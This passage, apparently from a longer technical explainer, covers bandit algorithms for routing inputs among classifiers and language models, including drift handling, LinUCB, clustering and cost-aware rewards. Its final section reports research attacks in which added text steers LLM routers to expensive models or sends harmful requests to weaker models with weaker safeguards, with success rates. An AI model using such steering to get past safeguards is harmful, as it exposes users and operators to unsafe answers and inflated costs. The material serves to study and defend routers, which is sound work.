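This reaches 0.90 only when n is 4,500. A greedy router would keep calling A for all of those messages and make about 450 more errors than if it had switched immediately. The delay is half the number of messages A handled before the change, so a router that had used A for 90,000 messages would need another 45,000 to switch. UCB1 and Thompson sampling would occasionally call B, but they rely on the same averages, so much of the delay would remain.

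Exponential weights based on total losses do no better. With full feedback, A would have about 450 fewer errors than B when A's accuracy dropped. B then makes 0.10 fewer errors per message than A, so B again takes 4,500 messages to catch up.

An improvement can be even harder to detect than a decline. If A recovers while the router is calling B, the router can detect the recovery only by trying A again. A router that tracks changes therefore has to discard or down-weight old results and keep exploring.

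### Ways to forget

A sliding window keeps only recent results. If the router looks at the last 500 messages and has sent nearly all of them to A, A's average falls below 0.90 after about 167 messages instead of 4,500.

But the window also discards evidence about the other models. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and three classifiers, only about 17 of the last 500 messages went to B. With so few results, B would look better than A roughly one time in five even if A were still at 95 per cent, and the router would wrongly switch to B until further calls corrected the error. A window over each model's own last 500 results would avoid this, but B's average might then include results from months ago.

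Discounting fades old results out gradually. The router multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ, slightly below 1, each time a message arrives. The average for model i after t messages becomes

x̄ᵢ = Σ γ^(t−s) rₛ / Σ γ^(t−s)

where both sums run over the messages s that the router sent to model i, and rₛ is the reward. With γ = 0.997, a result loses half its weight after about 231 messages. In the example, A's average falls below 0.90 after about 135 messages.

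If the router stops calling a model, the numerator and denominator of the model's discounted average shrink by the same factor, so the average does not change. But the denominator also serves as a count of the remaining evidence. In a discounted version of UCB1, a smaller count raises the model's exploration bonus, so the router eventually calls the model again.

When nothing changes, forgetting discards useful evidence. A router with a constant γ never accumulates more than about 333 messages' worth of evidence in total, so it keeps exploring for as long as it runs, and its regret grows linearly. It is also easier to mislead, because eighteen errors in a row, which an attacker may be able to cause deliberately, are enough to pull A's discounted average from 0.95 to below 0.90. An average over the full record would take 500 errors in a row to fall that far.

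Exp3.S, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced in the same paper as Exp3, limits how far behind a model can fall. After each update it adds a small share of the total weight to every model. If that share is 0.0001, B's weight never falls below about a ten-thousandth of A's. With a step size of 0.1, that is a deficit of about 92 errors, however long A has led, so B would catch up within about 920 messages on average.

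The theory for Exp3.S compares it with the best sequence of models instead of the best single one. If there are K models and the best sequence switches between them so that the T inputs fall into S stretches with one model each, the router's extra loss is at most of order √(SKT ln(KT)). Clipper's failure test had three stretches, five models and 20,000 queries, so the bound is about 1,860 extra errors, ignoring constant factors. This is more than nine errors per hundred queries, which makes the bound of little use for a test this short.

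All these methods need a setting that depends on how often things change, which nobody knows in advance. Another approach is to use an ordinary bandit algorithm and restart it after a change. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) combines such an algorithm with a change detector and a schedule of forced exploration, which gives the detector some results from every arm. Its theorem extends the ordinary algorithm's regret guarantee to environments that change abruptly, provided the changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart. Small weekly changes in senders' wording may not meet those conditions.

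### Tests with failing and drifting models

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) reports a test similar to Clipper's on a router for language models. The router is a contextual bandit with discounting (γ = 0.997) and a limit on average spending. It chose among a cheap model (Llama-3.1-8B), a mid-priced one (Mistral-Large) and an expensive one (Gemini-2.5-Pro) over three phases of 608 prompts. Another language model had scored every answer in advance on a scale from 0 to 1. Taberner-Miller lowered Mistral's score from about 0.92 to 0.75 in the second phase, without changing its price, and restored it in the third.

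With a medium budget, the router sent 71 per cent of prompts to Mistral in the first phase and 50 per cent in the second. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54 per cent. The average score was 0.885 in the first phase and 0.863 in the third. With a loose budget or none, the router recovered fully. Tight budgets probably slowed the recovery because the penalty for cost can outweigh the bonus that makes a router retry a neglected model.

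The size of the fault also affected recovery. Taberner-Miller counted a recovery as full if the score in the third phase reached 97 per cent of the score in the first. Within 608 prompts, the router recovered fully only when the degraded score was no more than about 17 per cent below the router's earlier average. With twice as many prompts, this limit rose to about 30 per cent. After the most severe faults, the router was still improving when the test ended.

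Tuning is another difficulty. When Taberner-Miller chose the settings by performance on stable data alone, the best γ was 1, meaning no forgetting. Including a simulated failure in the tuning led to 0.997, which lowered the stable-data score by only 0.08 per cent. The same model failed in the main test, though less severely, so this tuning may have helped the router there. She also checked the setting against failures of the other two models. The work is a preprint by one author, and all the failures it tests are simulated. The scores are fixed in advance, and the router receives one for every prompt, whereas real users rarely rate every response.

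Research on data streams deals with more natural changes, usually concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct labels changes over time. As *In-context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (2025) notes, different algorithms then perform best at different times, and one common response is an ensemble that weights its members by recent performance.

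In *Multi-armed bandit based online model selection for concept-drift adaptation*, Wilson, Chaudhury and Lall (2024) use a bandit to pick one learner at a time, both to make the prediction and to train on the result. The bandit occasionally tries promising alternatives, and each learner has its own drift detector. On 20 benchmark datasets, statistical tests found no reliable difference in accuracy between this method and the leading ensembles, though this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. The method also took less time and used smaller models than several of the ensembles. These results suggest that combining models can have only a small advantage when each model keeps adapting. In CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, *BanditClassifier* uses a bandit to choose which classifier to train on each new example, while the classifier with the best results so far makes the predictions.

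An ordinary bandit rule such as UCB can do badly when its arms are still learning. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) compared six ways of choosing among learning agents with different step sizes, where the best agent can change during training. Two methods designed for learning agents did better than UCB. The result may not carry over to a pool of finished classifiers, because these agents were still learning by trial and error.

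### Replacing the model in service

Some applications can't switch models with every input, because the model may be large and slow to move or users may need consistent behaviour. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) presents a bandit for these applications. It keeps one model in service while testing the whole pool in the background, and normally replaces that model only at the end of an evaluation window.

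Their example is a program that estimates bail for people awaiting trial and rewards models for fairness instead of accuracy. For each case, the program picks a model by Thompson sampling and runs it on copies of the case that cover every combination of gender and race. The model scores a success if its estimates vary by less than a set threshold, and a failure otherwise.

After each case, the system checks whether to close the window. It draws many random samples from the models' Beta distributions and calculates how much reward it might lose by settling on the current leader. Once this loss is below about 1 per cent in 95 per cent of the samples, the system closes the window and puts the model with the highest success rate into service.

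The next window can start from scratch or keep part of the record. With a memory of 10 per cent, the system multiplies both Beta parameters by 0.1, rounds down and keeps each at 1 or more. A model that ends one window with Beta(110, 2) starts the next with Beta(11, 1). This is discounting applied once per window instead of once per message. It preserves some of the earlier ranking but lets a few dozen new results overturn it.

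A model can also deteriorate during a window. After every case, the system therefore compares the model in service with the estimated best one and averages the shortfall over the window so far. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system switches to the second-ranked model before the window ends.

Anisetti and colleagues tested this on records from the Connecticut prison system, using simple classifiers of one type trained on different random samples. They dropped one of the original five, which had not come first in any of ten preliminary comparisons. The model in service changed less often with more memory, from an average of 34 times per experiment with a memory of 5 per cent to 20 times with 10 per cent and 16 times with 25 per cent.

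It is less clear whether the steadier choices were better. Anisetti and colleagues measured quality by checking where each chosen model ranked in the version without memory, with a larger penalty for a lower rank. The total penalty was 49 per cent higher with a memory of 25 per cent than with 5 per cent. But the memoryless ranking is also noisy. The remaining four models were similar, and each had come first in at least one preliminary comparison, so some of the penalty may come from sensibly ignoring noise.

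The results for early replacement have the same weakness. In 89 per cent of cases, the system's ranking at the end of the window confirmed that a replacement was needed. The figure was 81 per cent with a threshold of 5 per cent, and 92 per cent with a threshold of 25 per cent. Where a replacement was needed, the second-ranked model turned out to be the new leader 93 per cent of the time. The early decisions usually matched the later ones, but Anisetti and colleagues introduced no artificial fault, so they had no known moment of failure from which to measure the system's delay.

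## Choosing a model from the content of the input

Suppose the mail service has two new classifiers, D and E. Half of its messages are ordinary text, and the other half consist mostly of links. D is right on 95 per cent of text messages but only 45 per cent of link messages, while E is right on 65 per cent of text messages and 85 per cent of link messages. Overall, D is right on 70 per cent of messages and E on 75, so a router that uses only past results would settle on E. A router that sent text to D and links to E would be right on 90 per cent.

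Regret against the best single model does not include this loss, because E is that model. Work on contextual bandits uses a stricter regret that compares the router with the best model for each input's features. By this measure, a router that always calls E makes 15 extra errors per hundred messages for as long as it runs. *Stochastic Contextual Bandits with Known Reward Functions* (2016) similarly notes that UCB1's regret grows linearly when it ignores the context.

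Language models also have different strengths. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compares six models on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged several models' answers to each of 183,000 prompts. The strongest of the six gave the best answer 31.9 per cent of the time, and the runner-up 20.3 per cent. A router's possible gain is smaller than these figures suggest, because the best answer may be only slightly better than the next.

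### LinUCB

The standard contextual rule is LinUCB, which extends the optimism of UCB1 to inputs with features. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced it to choose articles for visitors to Yahoo's front page. The router describes each input by a column vector x of d numerical features. It assumes that model i's expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θᵢ that it has to learn.

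For each model, the router keeps a d × d feature matrix Mᵢ and a column bᵢ of d numbers. Mᵢ starts as the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and bᵢ starts at zero. For each input:

1. The router computes the features x.
2. It estimates the coefficients of every model:

   θ̂ᵢ = Mᵢ⁻¹ bᵢ

3. It computes an index for every model:

   indexᵢ = xᵀθ̂ᵢ + α √(xᵀ Mᵢ⁻¹ x)

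4. It calls the model with the highest index and observes the reward r.
5. It updates the record of that model only, adding x xᵀ to Mᵢ and r x to bᵢ.

Mᵢ records which features the model's past inputs had, and bᵢ records which features appeared with high rewards. Step 2 is ridge regression, a least-squares fit that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Starting Mᵢ at the identity matrix creates this pull, which prevents the first few results from producing extreme coefficients.

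The first part of the index is the predicted reward. The second is the uncertainty bonus, which is small if the model has handled many inputs like x and large if x has features the model has rarely received. The constant α sets how much the router explores. Li and colleagues give the value α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), for which the true expected reward differs from the prediction by at most the bonus with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the rewards are independent given the features. For δ = 0.05, α is 2.36. They add that this value may be too cautious and that a tuned α can yield a higher reward.

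### Two features, two models

For the mail service, let the first feature be the share of the message that is text and the second the share that is links. A pure text message is then (1, 0) and a pure link message (0, 1). Suppose the router has seen only pure messages so far, with these results:

| Classifier | Text messages | Link messages | Coefficients θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 18 right out of 19 | 2 right out of 4 | (0.90, 0.40) |
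| E | 3 right out of 4 | 8 right out of 9 | (0.60, 0.80) |

D's matrix has 20 and 5 on the diagonal, which are its 19 and 4 calls plus the initial 1, and zeros elsewhere. Its b is (18, 2). Dividing gives 18/20 = 0.90 and 2/5 = 0.40. With α = 1, the indices for three kinds of message are:

| Message | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text (1, 0) | 0.90 + 0.22 = 1.12 | 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 | D |
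| All links (0, 1) | 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 | 0.80 + 0.32 = 1.12 | E |
| Half and half (0.5, 0.5) | 0.65 + 0.25 = 0.90 | 0.70 + 0.27 = 0.97 | E |

The router can predict how each classifier will do on a mixed message, even though neither has handled one before. If E labels this message correctly, E's coefficients rise to (0.63, 0.81), so a single result changes the router's predictions for both text and links.

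Without the features, the same record would be misleading. D classified 20 of 23 messages correctly and E 11 of 13. Although E is the better classifier overall, D has the higher average, only because most of its messages were text.

At this stage, a router with α = 2.36 would send the text message to E, because E has handled only four text messages and its bonus would be more than 1. A low α risks permanently denying a good model one kind of input after a bad start, because with a constant α a neglected model's bonus does not keep growing as it does in UCB1. With α = 1, the router would stop sending text to E after E had handled about a dozen text messages at 65 per cent accuracy, since E's index would then stay below D's true accuracy of 95 per cent. That is the right decision here, but a better classifier with an equally poor start would also receive no more text.

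The prediction for mixed messages depends on the weighted-sum assumption. If E is much worse at links surrounded by text than at links alone, no pair of coefficients can capture that difference. Engineers could add a third feature for the mixture, but only if they already suspected the problem.

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. LinUCB got 12.5 per cent more clicks than a bandit without context, and the advantage was larger when there was less data.

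More features let the router draw finer distinctions, but they also slow its learning. *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) proves a regret bound of order √(Td) for an algorithm of this type, ignoring logarithms, and shows that no algorithm can do better in general. If each of K models has its own coefficients, the router must learn Kd numbers, and Li and colleagues give a bound of order √(KdT). For two models, two features and 10,000 inputs, this is 200. For ten models and 424 features, as in one router for language models, it is about 6,500, which is too large to guarantee anything useful over 10,000 inputs.

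### A separate bandit for each cluster

A simpler way to use context is to sort inputs into groups and run an ordinary bandit in each. A clustering algorithm such as k-means can form the groups by placing a chosen number of centres among past inputs and assigning each new input to the nearest one. The mail service might have a text cluster and a link cluster, each with its own copy of UCB1 or Exp3. The router can learn any ranking of the models within a cluster, so it needs no assumption about weighted sums.

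However, the copies share nothing. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) points out that learning in one context does not help in the others. For S clusters with a copy of Exp3 in each, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give a regret bound of

√(2TSK ln K)

With two models and 10,000 messages, this comes to about 235 extra errors for two clusters and 1,180 for fifty. They also prove a lower bound of order √(TSK) when the contexts all occur about equally often, so no algorithm can avoid extra errors of this order if the clusters have nothing in common. Slivkins gives a similar upper bound for copies of UCB1 and concludes that a large number of contexts calls for assuming some structure, such as the linear one in LinUCB.

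The number of clusters is a compromise between learning speed and uniformity. With a few large clusters, the bandits learn quickly, but a cluster may contain inputs that need different models, and its bandit can only find the model that is best for the mixture. Many small clusters are more uniform, but each bandit starts with no data. A message that is half text and half links also has to go into the text cluster, the link cluster, or a new cluster with no data.

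LinUCB with one yes-or-no feature per cluster is the same as a separate bandit per cluster. Each model's matrix stays diagonal, and the bonus becomes α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of inputs from that cluster the model has handled. A router can also combine the two methods. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes GreenServ, which gives LinUCB the prompt's cluster as one feature, alongside task type and text complexity. GreenServ chooses among 16 openly available language models and accounts for their measured energy use.

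Most of the clustering routers in the same survey are not bandits. UniRoute, for example, runs every model on a set of validation prompts, records each model's average error in each cluster, and sends a new prompt to the model with the lowest error in that prompt's cluster after adjusting for price. To add a model, engineers run it once on the validation prompts. The method requires full feedback in advance but no exploration after deployment.

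### Prompts, quality and cost

For language models, the features usually come from an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a small language model computes from the prompt, so that similar texts get similar lists. The reward has to include the price of a call as well, because the most capable model in the pool may cost many times as much as the cheapest. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, use

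r = w_q g − w_c c − w_ℓ ℓ − p

where g is the quality of the answer between 0 and 1, c is the cost and ℓ the delay, each divided by a fixed maximum and capped at 1, and p is a penalty for failures such as malformed output. The default weights are 1.0 for quality, 0.4 for cost and 0.3 for delay. Suppose an expensive model gives an answer of quality 0.9 at half the maximum cost and a fifth of the maximum delay. Its reward is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.64. A cheap model with quality 0.75, cost 0.05 and delay 0.1 gets 0.70, so the router learns to prefer the cheap one for such prompts.

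These weights fix a single trade-off for every user. BaRP, the router in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, instead takes the trade-off as part of the context. Each request comes with two weights that add up to 1, one for quality and one for cost. The reward is the quality weight times quality, minus the cost weight times capped cost. A neural network takes the prompt's embedding and the two weights and gives each model a probability.

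During training, BaRP draws the weights at random, samples a model according to the network's probabilities, and receives only that model's score and cost. If the reward is above the batch average, the training step raises the probability of choosing that model for similar requests. Otherwise, it lowers that probability. The objective also favours spread-out probabilities, so that the network keeps exploring. Once deployed, BaRP always picks the most probable model and stops learning, but the user can still change the weights. Raising the cost weight from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost by about 80 per cent, with a gradual loss of quality.

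The experiments used RouterBench, a collection of prompts with recorded answers and prices from many models, plus two question-answering datasets. BaRP averaged 73.6 per cent on the five tasks it trained on. Always calling the largest model gave 70.9 per cent, and two routers trained on full feedback, GraphRouter and RouterDC, got 65.4 and 63.7 per cent. Over all eight tasks, including three new to the router, BaRP cost about $0.47 per thousand prompts, compared with $3.29 for the largest model and $0.94 for GraphRouter.

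The saving is impressive, but the gain in quality over the largest model comes entirely from one of the five training tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, BaRP scored 43.0 and the largest model 29.2. On the other four tasks the two were almost level, at 81.2 and 81.3. The comparison also has no row for the best single model, which is not necessarily the largest. GraphRouter and RouterDC beat the largest model on Natural Questions too, so some other model in the pool must be better at that task.

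The results also don't show that bandit feedback is better than full feedback. Full feedback includes everything BaRP received and more, so the older routers must have done worse because of how they used it. BaRP also went through its training prompts 100 times and drew a model each time, so unlike a router in service, it could receive several models' results for the same prompt.

### Learning from comparisons

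Users may find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to score a single answer. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* uses these preferences to train a contextual bandit. For each prompt, the router picks two models, shows the user both answers and learns from the user's choice. The regret in each round is the utility of the best model minus the average utility of the two models picked, where utility covers both quality and cost. Total regret therefore stops growing only when both picks are the best model.

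The method assumes that the user prefers the first answer with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the utilities of the two models for that prompt. A difference of 1 makes the better answer win 73 per cent of the time, and a difference of 0.2 only 55 per cent, so the router needs many comparisons to separate models that are nearly equal. To choose, it uses a form of Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over the coefficients of the utility function, draws two sets of coefficients from it, and calls the best model according to each. Every answered prompt costs two calls.

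The utility depends on features of the prompt and the model together, so the router also needs an embedding for each model. In a simulation on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, regret kept growing at an almost constant rate with two obvious ways of producing model embeddings from a general-purpose OpenAI encoder. The successful method fine-tunes an encoder on a small set of prompts so that prompts from the same category lie close together. It then represents each model by a weighted average of the categories, with more weight on those the model is good at. With these embeddings, the router's regret levelled off on RouterBench and on MixInstruct, a set of instructions with answers from several models. But the weights come from scores measured in advance, so the router did not learn the models' strengths from comparisons alone.

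### Guessing the missing rewards

In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on past benchmark data to guess the rewards of models that the router did not call ("surrogate rewards"). A second predictor estimates how the models' performance is related on the current prompt, and the algorithm uses this estimate to choose which models receive a guess.

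The first algorithm, CABS-C, corrects the guesses for each model's average bias and then fits one set of coefficients to the real and guessed rewards together. If every round includes m accurate guesses, the K in the regret bound shrinks to K/(m + 1). With ten models and four accurate guesses per round, the bound is the same as it would be for two models without guesses. Inaccurate guesses add a term to the bound that grows with their errors and can outweigh the benefit.

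The second algorithm, CABS-D, limits this risk by running two learners, one that uses only real rewards and one that also uses the guesses. It mixes their choices with exponential weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret bound is the smaller of the two learners' bounds. In the linear version, CABS-D beat CABS-C at every price level on RouterBench and on SPROUT, another routing dataset.

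Real rewards may be scarce, because each one needs a person or a strong model to judge the answer (how far to trust such judges is a separate problem). Wei and colleagues limit the router to m ratings for T prompts. Their algorithm for bandit feedback chooses models with an index like LinUCB's. After every T/m prompts that a model handles, the router requests one rating for it. The rated prompt need not be the latest. From all the unrated prompts the model has handled, the router picks the one that would increase the determinant of M the most, which is roughly the prompt whose features are least covered by the ratings so far.

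The simulation used 60,000 Nectar prompts, six models and 40 features. The table gives the total regret for three budgets. In the last column, each feedback request returns the rewards of all six models.

| Rounds with feedback | Bandit, rates latest answer | Bandit, looks back | All six models, looks back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,790 | 3,583 | 673 |
| 5,000 | 3,021 | 2,296 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 2,091 | 1,568 | 74 |

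Looking back helps with bandit feedback, especially with a larger budget. The difference between the last two columns is much larger, and only part of it comes from the number of ratings. Rating all six models on 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 ratings and gives a regret of 673, while 20,000 ratings of single answers give 1,568. The theoretical bounds are about equal for equal numbers of ratings, so the rest of the difference probably comes from exploration. The bandit router has to call models it is uncertain about, and users receive those answers. Running the other five models on 1,000 of the 60,000 prompts would add only about 8 per cent to the number of calls. On these figures, a service that can afford the extra calls should evaluate its whole pool on a small sample of prompts.

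### What online learning adds

A contextual router that starts with no data can do worse than a router without context. *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (Tekin and Liu, 2026) tests several online routers on 11 models that answer questions about images. On MMMU, a benchmark of such questions from many academic subjects, the contextual router LinUCB was right 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for Thompson sampling without context and 57.8 per cent for the best single model. LinUCB also trailed Thompson sampling on the other three benchmarks. Tekin and Liu attribute this to LinUCB's linear reward model, which they say cannot capture questions that combine text and images. LinUCB probably also did worse because it has to estimate far more than Thompson sampling, which needs only a single average per model.

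Their own router uses a neural network and a running record of which models do well in each category. It reached 56.7 per cent on MMMU and scored below the best single model on all four benchmarks. Only a version that could consult several models and write a combined answer beat every model in the pool. The comparison is slightly unfair to the routers, because the best model is known only afterwards and they had to find it while answering. But a service that had tested the 11 models in advance would have gained nothing from any of the methods that call one model per question. At least one model was right on 82 per cent of the MMMU questions, so better routing could in principle have gained a lot.

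Sridhar and colleagues compare online routers with routers trained once. The score is accuracy minus a penalty for cost, limited to the range from 0 to 1. These are the results for the lowest of their three price levels, where accuracy matters most:

| Router | Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT, trained once | 0.512 | 0.646 | 0.762 |
| LinUCB, bandit feedback | 0.488 | 0.628 | 0.758 |
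| CABS-D, bandit feedback plus guesses | 0.533 | 0.675 | 0.772 |
| LinUCB, full feedback | 0.563 | 0.684 | 0.796 |

Ordinary LinUCB scores below CARROT on all three datasets, except at the highest price level, where it is well ahead on RouterBench (0.508 against 0.396) and SPROUT (0.611 against 0.456) and still slightly behind on the Open LLM Leaderboard. CABS-D beats CARROT at every price level, though once by only 0.0003. Since CABS-D also relies on a predictor trained in advance, this is some evidence that online learning adds to offline training, but the two methods differ in more than the online updates. The table also omits the best single model.

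OrcaRouter combines the two stages explicitly. Bao and colleagues first run all ten models in the pool on a set of prompts and fit LinUCB's coefficients to the full results. The router then continues with ordinary LinUCB updates from bandit feedback. Its 424 features consist of a 384-number embedding and 40 handmade features such as prompt length. They tested it on RouterArena, a public benchmark of 8,400 prompts whose score combines accuracy with cost:

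| Router | Score |
|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat, the best single model | 70.31 |
| LinUCB, bandit feedback only | 69.81 |
| Best of four bandit-only variants | 70.74 |
| OrcaRouter, offline fit plus bandit updates | 72.08 |
| Full-feedback fit on the test prompts themselves | 74.05 |
| Best model for every prompt | 80.72 |

With bandit feedback alone, the router learned almost nothing of value beyond which model is best overall, possibly because it had too little data. One pass through the 5,000 training prompts gives each model about 500 results on average, from which the router has to estimate 424 coefficients. Full feedback would give each model 5,000 results.

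OrcaRouter's score is 1.8 points above that of DeepSeek-chat, which is about a sixth of the gap between DeepSeek-chat and a perfect choice of model. Its accuracy was 75.5 per cent, compared with 70.3 for DeepSeek-chat, at ten times the price ($1.00 against $0.10 per thousand prompts). Bao and colleagues give no score for the router after the offline stage alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the bandit updates. They also switched off learning during the test. RouterArena's prompts and models do not change while the test runs, so a router loses little by not learning. The case for online learning is stronger when a model deteriorates in service, as in Taberner-Miller's simulated failures.

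The context informs the router's choices. When Bao and colleagues removed all features of the prompt, the router sent everything to DeepSeek-chat. But rewording a prompt without changing its meaning made the router pick a different model in 16.7 per cent of cases, because the top two models often had nearly equal indices. Bao and colleagues reduced this to 2.4 per cent by breaking near-ties in favour of the model with the higher average reward in training. This rule lowered the router's RouterArena score by about 0.86 points, nearly half of its lead over DeepSeek-chat.

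## Inputs written to steer the router

If a router reads the input before choosing a model, whoever writes the input has some control over the choice. Suppose the mail service's LinUCB router has learned the accuracies of D (95 per cent on text, 45 on links) and E (65 and 85) so well that its exploration bonuses are negligible. For a message with a share s of text, it predicts an accuracy of 0.95s + 0.45(1 − s) for D and 0.65s + 0.85(1 − s) for E, so it chooses D when s exceeds 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

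A fraudster whose message consists of links can therefore add harmless text until that text makes up 60 per cent of the message. The router then predicts 75 per cent for D and 73 per cent for E, so it picks D. If the added text doesn't change how hard the links are to judge, the message's chance of getting through rises from 15 to 55 per cent.

### Three kinds of harm

Routers for language models often choose between a cheap, weak model and an expensive, strong one. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three harms that steering the router can cause.

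The first is higher cost, which results when added text makes an easy query look hard and the router sends it to the expensive model. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes how a customer might gain from this. If an application charges less per query than the strong model costs, because it expects to send most queries to the weak one, a customer who always reaches the strong model gets it for less than it costs. Other attackers may only want to increase the operator's bill.

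An attacker can also make answers worse by steering hard queries to the weak model. Users have no reason to do this to their own queries, so the attacker has to intercept a query and alter it before it reaches the router.

The third harm is that a user can steer a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. Such a user wants the model most likely to comply, and doesn't need access to anyone else's traffic to reach it.

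### Steering towards the expensive model

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers from the RouteLLM project. Each router scores how much a query needs the strong model and sends it there if the score passes a threshold. One router compares the query with earlier ones. Another uses matrix factorisation, which combines learned lists of numbers for the query and the model. The other two are versions of language models, the small BERT and the larger Llama-3-8B. At the thresholds used, the routers sent about half of all queries to the strong model. The attack added the same short text to every query.

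When the attacker had full knowledge of the router, the attack sent the strong model between 73 and 100 per cent of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. It redirected all of them in six of the twelve combinations of router and question set, and it never moved a query from the strong model to the weak one. When the attacker could practise only on a different router, tailoring a text to each query succeeded between 11 and 100 per cent of the time.

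The added text misled the router but had little effect on the language models, and the answers did not get worse. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose from 44–50 per cent to 63–67 per cent because the strong model is better at maths.

The same texts also worked on commercial routers that Shafran and colleagues could not inspect. In tests from late 2024 with 72 open-ended questions, they moved 79 to 91 per cent of weak-model queries on Unify to the strong model, depending on which open-source router the texts had been developed on, and raised the bill by a factor of about 1.7. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 texts sent every query to GPT-4o, raising the cost from $0.03 to $0.25, and the rest had no effect. On NotDiamond, the texts moved only 15 to 21 per cent of weak-model queries, but the router already sent 82 per cent of ordinary queries to the strong model.

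### Steering towards the weak model

Zhang and colleagues tested the same four open-source routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one. In the results below, the attacker could see the router's scores but not its internals. The first three columns give the percentage of queries the attack moved, out of those that would otherwise have gone to the other model. The last column gives the percentage of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, before and after the attack on safeguards.

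| Router | Maths, to strong model | Maths, to weak model | Harmful prompts, to weak model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 98.6 | 74.2 | 23.4 | 45.2 → 52.4 |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2 | 94.8 | 92.4 | 42.8 → 73.4 |
| Comparison with earlier queries | 89.6 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 45.2 → 58.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 40.4 → 39.5 |

Steering a query to the weak model is harder, probably because unusual added text tends to make a query look more complex. On multiple-choice questions, the attack on the Llama-based router backfired, reducing the weak model's share from 50 to 32.5 per cent. Where the attack worked, accuracy fell sharply, for example from 38 to 15 per cent on the maths problems with the matrix factorisation router.

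Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker with no access to the router, who moved 41 to 90 per cent of maths queries to the strong model. But they prepared this attack using the same four routers, so the results probably overstate what a real outsider could do. They also cite, but did not test, a security company's 2025 claim that a few ordinary words could make GPT-5's router send harmful requests to a weaker model.

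The harmful prompts were 50 requests, each in a plain version and four versions designed to get around safeguards. The weak model gave harmful answers to 76 per cent of these prompts and the strong model to 10.4 per cent. The thresholds sent half of the prompts to each model, so the routed systems gave harmful answers about four times as often as the strong model alone, even without an attack on the router.

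### Routers that follow the topic

Some routers are easy to steer because they respond to a query's subject more than to its difficulty. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave three of the RouteLLM routers simple coding and arithmetic questions, chosen so that a weak model would answer them as well as a strong one. The routers sent 92 to 100 per cent of these questions to the strong model. Adding words from maths or programming to queries on other subjects changed 98 per cent of the routing decisions on average. But Shafran and colleagues had little success when they added instructions telling the router to treat a query as complex. The results suggest that these routers react to vocabulary rather than follow instructions.

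Kassem and colleagues also sent the routers 50 plainly worded harmful requests. The matrix factorisation router sent 4 per cent of them to the strong model, the BERT router 8 per cent and the Llama-based router 48 per cent. The strong model, GPT-4o, refused all such requests, while the weak model, Mistral-7B, complied with every one. Most of the requests therefore went to the less safe model, even though they were not written to steer the router.

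Two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock sent 69 and 10 per cent of the harmful requests to their stronger models. The routers had different weak models, which may have refused the requests, so the lower figure alone is not evidence of harm.

### What carries over to a router that keeps learning

These three studies mostly attack routers that were trained once. The RouteLLM routers do not learn from the queries they handle, and Unify's scoring network was also trained in advance. NotDiamond and OpenRouter do not disclose how their routers work. None of the studies attacks a bandit that updates after every answer.

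The results should carry over most directly to contextual bandits that stop learning in service, as BaRP does and as OrcaRouter did during its test, because such a router is also a fixed scoring function of the input. LinUCB is also fixed between updates, and after tens of thousands of inputs a single update hardly changes it. OrcaRouter's sensitivity to harmless rewording suggests that deliberate rewording would steer it.

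Continued learning can correct some of the damage. Suppose the mail service's router keeps a separate record for messages that are about 80 per cent text, on which D is right 85 per cent of the time and E 69 per cent. Fraudsters then send link messages padded to fit this group, and D gets only 45 per cent of them right. If these make up more than 40 per cent of the group, D's average falls below 69 per cent and the router switches to E. With a smaller share, the router keeps using D and the padded messages keep getting through. Switching to E also lowers accuracy on the ordinary messages in the group by 16 points.

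This correction depends on reported errors, but a user who wanted a harmful answer will not report it and may give it a high rating. That rating would train the router to send more such requests to the weak model.

Exploration may create a further weakness. LinUCB adds a bonus for unfamiliar features, so an attacker could use unusual text to reach the least tested model in the pool, even if its predicted reward is low. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies tests it.

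### Contexts altered during learning

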